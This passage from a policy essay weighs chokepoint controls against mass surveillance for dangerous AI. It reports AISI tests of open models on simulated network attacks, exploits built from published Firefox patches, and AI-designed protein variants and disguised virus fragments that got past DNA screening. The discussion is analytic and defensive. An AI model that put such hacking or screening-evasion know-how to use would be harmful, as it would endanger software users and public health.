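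The evidence is weakest on what happens after the software identifies someone. In Xinjiang and Iran, large numbers of armed people carried out the enforcement. Tokson describes Chinese police robots that recognise and follow wanted people, but for now most of these robots then wait for an officer to arrive.

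## Whether dangerous uses can be stopped without watching everyone

A government can stop a dangerous activity without watching the whole population if the activity has to pass through a chokepoint, a scarce input or service that few people supply. Bomb material was the chokepoint for nuclear weapons, and governments could guard it without watching most people. AI has chokepoints too, but some of them may not last.

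### Developers, suppliers or the public

Officials could place restrictions on the few companies that build the strongest models, on physical inputs such as chips and synthetic DNA, or on everyone.

Restrictions on developers intrude least. Officials can test a model before its release, and the developer can refuse dangerous requests, ban customers who keep making them and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. Users lose some privacy because the developer has to check their requests, but the checks cover only that company's product. These restrictions stop working once somebody steals or publishes an equally capable model.

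Restrictions on physical inputs mostly affect businesses and laboratories. A chip exporter may have to find out who is buying, and a DNA company may have to check what a customer has ordered. Such rules fail when the input becomes cheap, easy to smuggle or unnecessary. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, has nearly 3 trillion parameters. At half a byte each, they take up about 1.5 terabytes of memory, as much as 47 gaming cards with 32 gigabytes each. Few people own that much hardware, but many could rent it, so rules could also target the companies that rent out computers. Those rules would probably work only for a limited time. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of the research group's findings, includes one from August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware catch up with the best models within a year.

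Restricting the public means controlling what people do on their own computers. A government might require every computer to report which models it runs, and would then have to search for computers that didn't. This is the only option that could still prevent misuse after thousands of people had downloaded a dangerous model, but it is also by far the most intrusive. Against a threat as severe as the one Bostrom describes, it would have to stop nearly every attempt, so a few hidden computers could defeat it.

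### How long a lead lasts

If open-weight models match restricted ones within months, limits on developers only delay dangerous uses. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), measured that delay for hacking by comparing models on 70 short tasks and on simulated networks. Breaking into one of the networks requires 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the short tasks, the best open model at the time, GLM-5.2, did as well as closed models released four months earlier. On the networks, it did as well as one released nearly seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. In October, Barry put the gap at six to seven months.

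In the latest measurement, an open model matched a closed one from about five months earlier. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, tested Kimi on three new networks. Kimi's parameters became public in November, and Mythos 5 is an Anthropic model from June. Martin (2026) reports the details in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*. On a small corporate network, Kimi completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, which is too few attempts to say which is better. Each successful attack by Kimi cost about $42. Nobody was defending the networks, so a well-guarded company would be harder to break into. Both models failed on the hardest network, where two newer closed models from OpenAI had succeeded. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open models to reach the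 level of today's best closed ones in 2027.

A model can score far below its rivals on a test and still be only a short time behind them. In July, the previous model, Kimi K3, scored 32.2% on hacking tasks in a joint British and American test, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). About three months later, Moonshot, the Beijing company that makes Kimi, announced the successor.

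Moonshot tried to limit the hacking skills of its freely available model Kimi K3.1 Pro by removing material related to cyberattacks from its training, as Constantin reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained without these cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%. Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%, so the cuts cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement. Moonshot wanted to avoid extending what freely available models could do, and by its own count it succeeded, because a rival open model from DeepSeek scored 85.7%. That is a modest standard, since it lets each company release a model nearly as capable as its competitors' open models. AISI also found that Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of the hacking tasks AISI gave it.

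Removing dangerous material from training data may work better for biology than for hacking. Finding flaws in programs takes much the same knowledge as writing programs, so a model that is good at programming will tend to be good at hacking. Virology is easier to separate from the rest of what a model learns. In *Deep Ignorance*, Kyle O'Brien and colleagues (2025) filtered text relevant to biological threats out of the training data of small models. The models still lacked most of that knowledge after further training on 300 million tokens of such text. But they could use dangerous information if someone supplied it, and nobody can make every developer filter their training data.

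Whether five months is long enough depends on how quickly defenders repair flaws. Suppose a software owner learns of flaws when a restricted model finds them. If the owner repairs half of the remaining flaws every two months, 18% will be left when an open model catches up five months later, compared with 71% if repairing half takes ten months.

### Whom the measures of 2026 bound

Governments did a good deal about AI in 2026, nearly all of it aimed at developers.

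| Measure | Whom it bound | Effect on ordinary users |
|---|---|---|
| US order on early access to models, June | Developers who agree to take part | Possibly a later release |
| US export controls, June | Anthropic | Two models unavailable for nearly three weeks |
| EU powers over general-purpose models, August | Companies that provide such models in the EU | None so far, though a model could disappear from the market |
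| White House accord, September | Six companies that signed voluntarily | None so far |
| China's draft export controls, October | Exporters of 23 AI technologies | None on people using websites or apps |

The June order lets the US government examine the most advanced models for up to a month before release. Developers can choose whether to take part, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump signs an executive order to vet top AI models* (2026). The order also directs agencies to protect federal systems against AI-enabled attacks, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) points out that the administration has not published the resulting framework, so outsiders don't know which models it covers.

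The export controls that made Anthropic withdraw its Mythos and Fable models came ten days after the order. *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) discusses the directive, which told the company to halt foreign use of both models. To obey such a directive while still serving Americans, a company would have to establish every customer's nationality. A rule that formally binds one company can therefore lead to identity checks on millions of people.

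In the September accord, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX made voluntary commitments to the White House. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reports that they have until the end of December to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors. It is too early to say whether the auditors will find anything or be free to publish what they find.

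The European Union has firmer powers. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (The Next Web, August 2026) reports that since 2 August the European Commission can evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers would work against a company with European customers but would do much less about a model file that people had already copied.

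China's draft would restrict exports of 23 technologies. *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (InternetUA, 2026), a Ukrainian article based on Reuters reporting, says the draft would ban exports of technology for generating malicious software with AI. But *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, October 2026) reports that it exempts technology that is already public and offers simpler licensing for open-source exports. The draft therefore seems unlikely to stop Moonshot from publishing its next model.

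The American rules have a similar gap. The White House framework reportedly leaves out open models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Congress or the president might have trouble adding them. Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that a series of rulings has left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open models.

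None of the five measures appears to require monitoring the general public. The people most affected were customers of closed models, and companies added restrictions of their own. In December, Anthropic said it would block all customers from using Claude to work on breaking encryption, after reports that the National Security Agency had pressed AI companies to curb such research. A cryptographer who used Claude for this work now has to find another tool, while someone running Kimi on a rented server is unaffected. So far, the restrictions have mainly affected people whom companies can identify and who are willing to use a monitored service, and criminals are less likely to be among them.

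### Flaws found, fixed and exploited

The case for resilience is that strong defences make such restrictions less necessary. Software security is the best place to test this claim, because AI now finds large numbers of flaws and people keep statistics on what happens to them.

*Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (Clubic, November 2026) reports that more than 100,000 flaws had been recorded by mid-November, over twice the total for all of 2025. The security company VulnCheck credits most of the surge to AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%. If that share is right, attackers had about 1,400 usable flaws by mid-November, about twice as many as in 2025, when they had fewer than 700. The share may also rise, since some of the flaws are only weeks old.

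Large companies are fixing more security flaws to match. *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (Krebs on Security, October 2026) reports that Microsoft fixed more flaws that month than in any earlier full year. Microsoft has thousands of engineers and can send updates straight to its customers' computers.

Elsewhere, repairs lag far behind. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws its models have found, many of them in other people's software. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws that the ledger marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, November 2026), so about 4% were marked as fixed. Some maintainers may have fixed a flaw without telling anyone, and some reports were probably recent. Even so, a small team that receives hundreds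 of accurate reports has to write and test every repair, and finding flaws faster doesn't help it do that. AI could write more of the repairs, but someone has to check that they don't break anything.

Repairs can also help attackers. Firefox browser developers publish corrected code before the update reaches users, and anyone who compares the old and new code can work out what was wrong. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, gave this task to GLM 5.3, an open model. It produced working attacks on six Firefox releases for roughly $1,000 each, and the attacks needed only one click from the victim. Developers can respond by shipping updates sooner after publishing the code, but organisations that test every update for weeks before installing it will be exposed for longer.

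In October 2026, so many critical security flaws came out at once that people called it "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, mentions reports that emergency security teams were under strain and takes the strain as a sign that the system was working. He expects the rise in known flaws to take a long time to level off. His reading is reasonable for that month, but teams already under strain have little capacity left to handle a worse month.

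Supporters of open models point out that defenders can use them too. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. A critic quoted in the same article replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Both points are right because they concern different defenders. Hugging Face has many AI engineers, while a hospital may run a scanner whose manufacturer stopped updating it years ago. In a Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Kapoor and Narayanan propose that governments pay for AI-assisted security tests at schools, hospitals and power grids, where the evidence suggests the money would do the most good.

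Defences have kept pace with attacks in the best-funded parts of the software industry but fallen behind in much of the rest. The damage has been serious but recoverable, and nobody has needed to monitor every computer to contain it.

### Screening DNA orders

Defences against an engineered virus have to be ready before the first attack. One defence is to screen orders for synthetic DNA. Most laboratories order long pieces of DNA from companies instead of making them, and a company can compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is.

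Suppliers' screening of orders did badly in a 2024 test. With the FBI's approval, Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 sent them. The fragments were harmless by themselves, and turning them into a live virus would take considerable skill. But the disguises were simple, such as attaching a piece of the virus to unrelated DNA.

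AI can produce better disguises for harmful proteins. A protein can often keep its function after many of its building blocks change, so software that looks for familiar sequences may miss the altered version. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues used open-source AI tools to design more than 70,000 variants of 72 harmful proteins. Existing screening software missed many of them. The researchers helped the software's makers update it, and it then caught on average 97% of the variants most likely to still work. They didn't manufacture the proteins, so nobody knows how many of the remaining 3% would have been dangerous.

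This is a good example of defenders using a head start, because the researchers kept the details confidential until suppliers had updated their software. But the number of suppliers that screen orders matters at least as much as how accurately they do it. Suppose that 95 of 100 suppliers catch 97% of dangerous orders and the other five don't screen. An attacker who picks a supplier at random succeeds about 8% of the time, but one who finds out which five don't screen succeeds every time, even if the other 95 improve their software.

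Only a law can reliably get the last five suppliers to screen orders, and it would need to apply in every country that makes DNA. The 2024 American framework covered purchases made with federal research money, which leaves out privately funded buyers, and in May 2025 President Trump told officials to revise it. Buyers can also bypass the suppliers with benchtop machines that make short pieces of DNA, though the manufacturers could build screening into them. Even strict rules would affect only the tiny part of the population that buys DNA or these machines.

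### Checking for one thing only

Screening has its own privacy problem. A drug company's DNA order may reveal its next product, and a published list of dangerous sequences would help an attacker. Andrew Trask and colleagues (2020) use the term "structured transparency" for arrangements that let someone learn a particular fact from data while controlling what else the data reveals. For example, an airport sniffer dog can show police whether a suitcase contains explosives without revealing its other contents.

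SecureDNA, a free screening system, does something similar with cryptography. Carsten Baum and colleagues (2024) describe it in *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*. The supplier's software cuts each order into short overlapping stretches, as short as 30 letters of genetic code, and turns each stretch into a number. It then checks whether that number matches one on a list of hazards, without revealing the number or having access to the list.

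A toy version with small numbers shows how this works. All multiplication keeps only the remainder after division by 23.

1. A stretch of the order becomes the number 3. The supplier picks a secret power, 4, and calculates 3⁴ = 81, which leaves a remainder of 12. It sends out only the 12.
2. Two separate key servers hold the secret powers 2 and 5. They raise 12 to those powers and send back 6 and 18.
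3. The supplier multiplies 6 by 18 and gets 16. It then removes its own secret power by cubing, which gives 2. (Cubing undoes the fourth power because, for the numbers used here, the twelfth power of a number is the number itself.)
4. The supplier sends the 2 to a database of hazards, which the key servers' powers have scrambled in the same way. If the list contains a 2, the stretch matches a hazard.

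The result is the same as raising 3 to the seventh power, but nobody had to reveal the 3 to the servers or the 7 to the supplier. Anyone could find numbers this small by trying every possibility, but the real system uses numbers too large for that to work. Baum and colleagues ran the system on 67 million letters of DNA from suppliers in the United States, Europe and China.

The method has several weaknesses. If enough key-server operators conspired with the database's operator, they could test guesses about what a customer had ordered. Someone who could submit unlimited queries could learn what is on the list of hazards, so the system has to limit queries, which requires knowing who is submitting them. The check finds only the listed hazards and the variants its makers predicted, so a new design could pass.

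The most serious weakness is that customers can't see what they are being checked for. This is acceptable for DNA, where the worst a bad list can do is block some legitimate research. It would be much more dangerous for private messages. In 2021, Apple announced a system that would use related cryptography to check photos for known images of child abuse before people uploaded them. Critics objected that a government could demand that Apple add other images, such as protest posters, and users would have no way of knowing. Apple abandoned the plan in 2022. Independent experts could inspect a secret list and certify what it contains, but people would have to trust those experts, even after a change of government.

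This would be even harder to apply to conversations with AI. A dangerous DNA sequence is dangerous whoever orders it, but a question about a software flaw may come from an attacker or from the person who has to fix it. Screening software would have to assess the whole conversation, and its mistakes would expose innocent people. Privacy-preserving checks can make screening less intrusive where conversations already pass through a provider, but they can't reach someone who runs an open model offline, because that conversation is never sent anywhere.

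Nielsen's hope for surveillance that provably protects liberty therefore looks realistic for a few narrow purposes, but nobody has shown how to build such surveillance for everything a person might do with a computer.

### Who holds the chokepoint

Controls at chokepoints avoid monitoring the whole public, but they give power to whoever runs them. Heath (2026) objects in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* that the June order relies on broad executive discretion and seeks to avoid accountability in the courts. Officials who can keep dangerous models from terrorists can use the same power to deny useful models to critics or reserve them for themselves. Companies also gain power, because if Anthropic can decide that nobody may use Claude to study weaknesses in encryption, it can make similar decisions about other subjects, with or without pressure from an intelligence agency.

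A chokepoint gives more power to whoever controls it when the restricted thing has more uses. A company that screens DNA orders can refuse to sell DNA, but that power is of little use for taking over a country. Whoever decides who can use the strongest AI has power over something that helps with nearly everything, including coups. Where there is a choice, restricting the specialised materials needed at the end of a dangerous project is therefore safer than restricting the general tool that helps at the start. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, similarly argues that export controls can still work after a model's release, but only at the right chokepoints.

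Wide access to AI models spreads power, but may lead to demands for monitoring. If someone used a downloaded model to shut down a city's hospitals, no company could hand over records of the use or close the user's account. Politicians would probably ask internet providers, computer makers and companies that rent out servers to watch their customers.

A time limit on restricted access could reduce both dangers. Developers might give a new model to defenders first and release it more widely after six months, so nobody keeps an exclusive advantage for long. The gap between closed and open models already has roughly this effect, although nobody planned it. But a delay is useful only if a defence exists and people install it in time. That is plausible for a browser flaw, but much less so for a model that can design a pathogen no vaccine protects against. The case is stronger for keeping such a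 model restricted indefinitely, and for letting outsiders check those who hold it.

Hacking is hard to stop for a different reason. It requires only a computer and a connection, so there is no real equivalent to DNA screening. Once open models are good enough at hacking, the main alternatives to watching users are to repair software faster and to keep hospitals and power grids working through an attack. Governments that want to avoid monitoring have a practical reason to pay for this work now, because they have about five months' notice and thousands of known flaws are still unrepaired.
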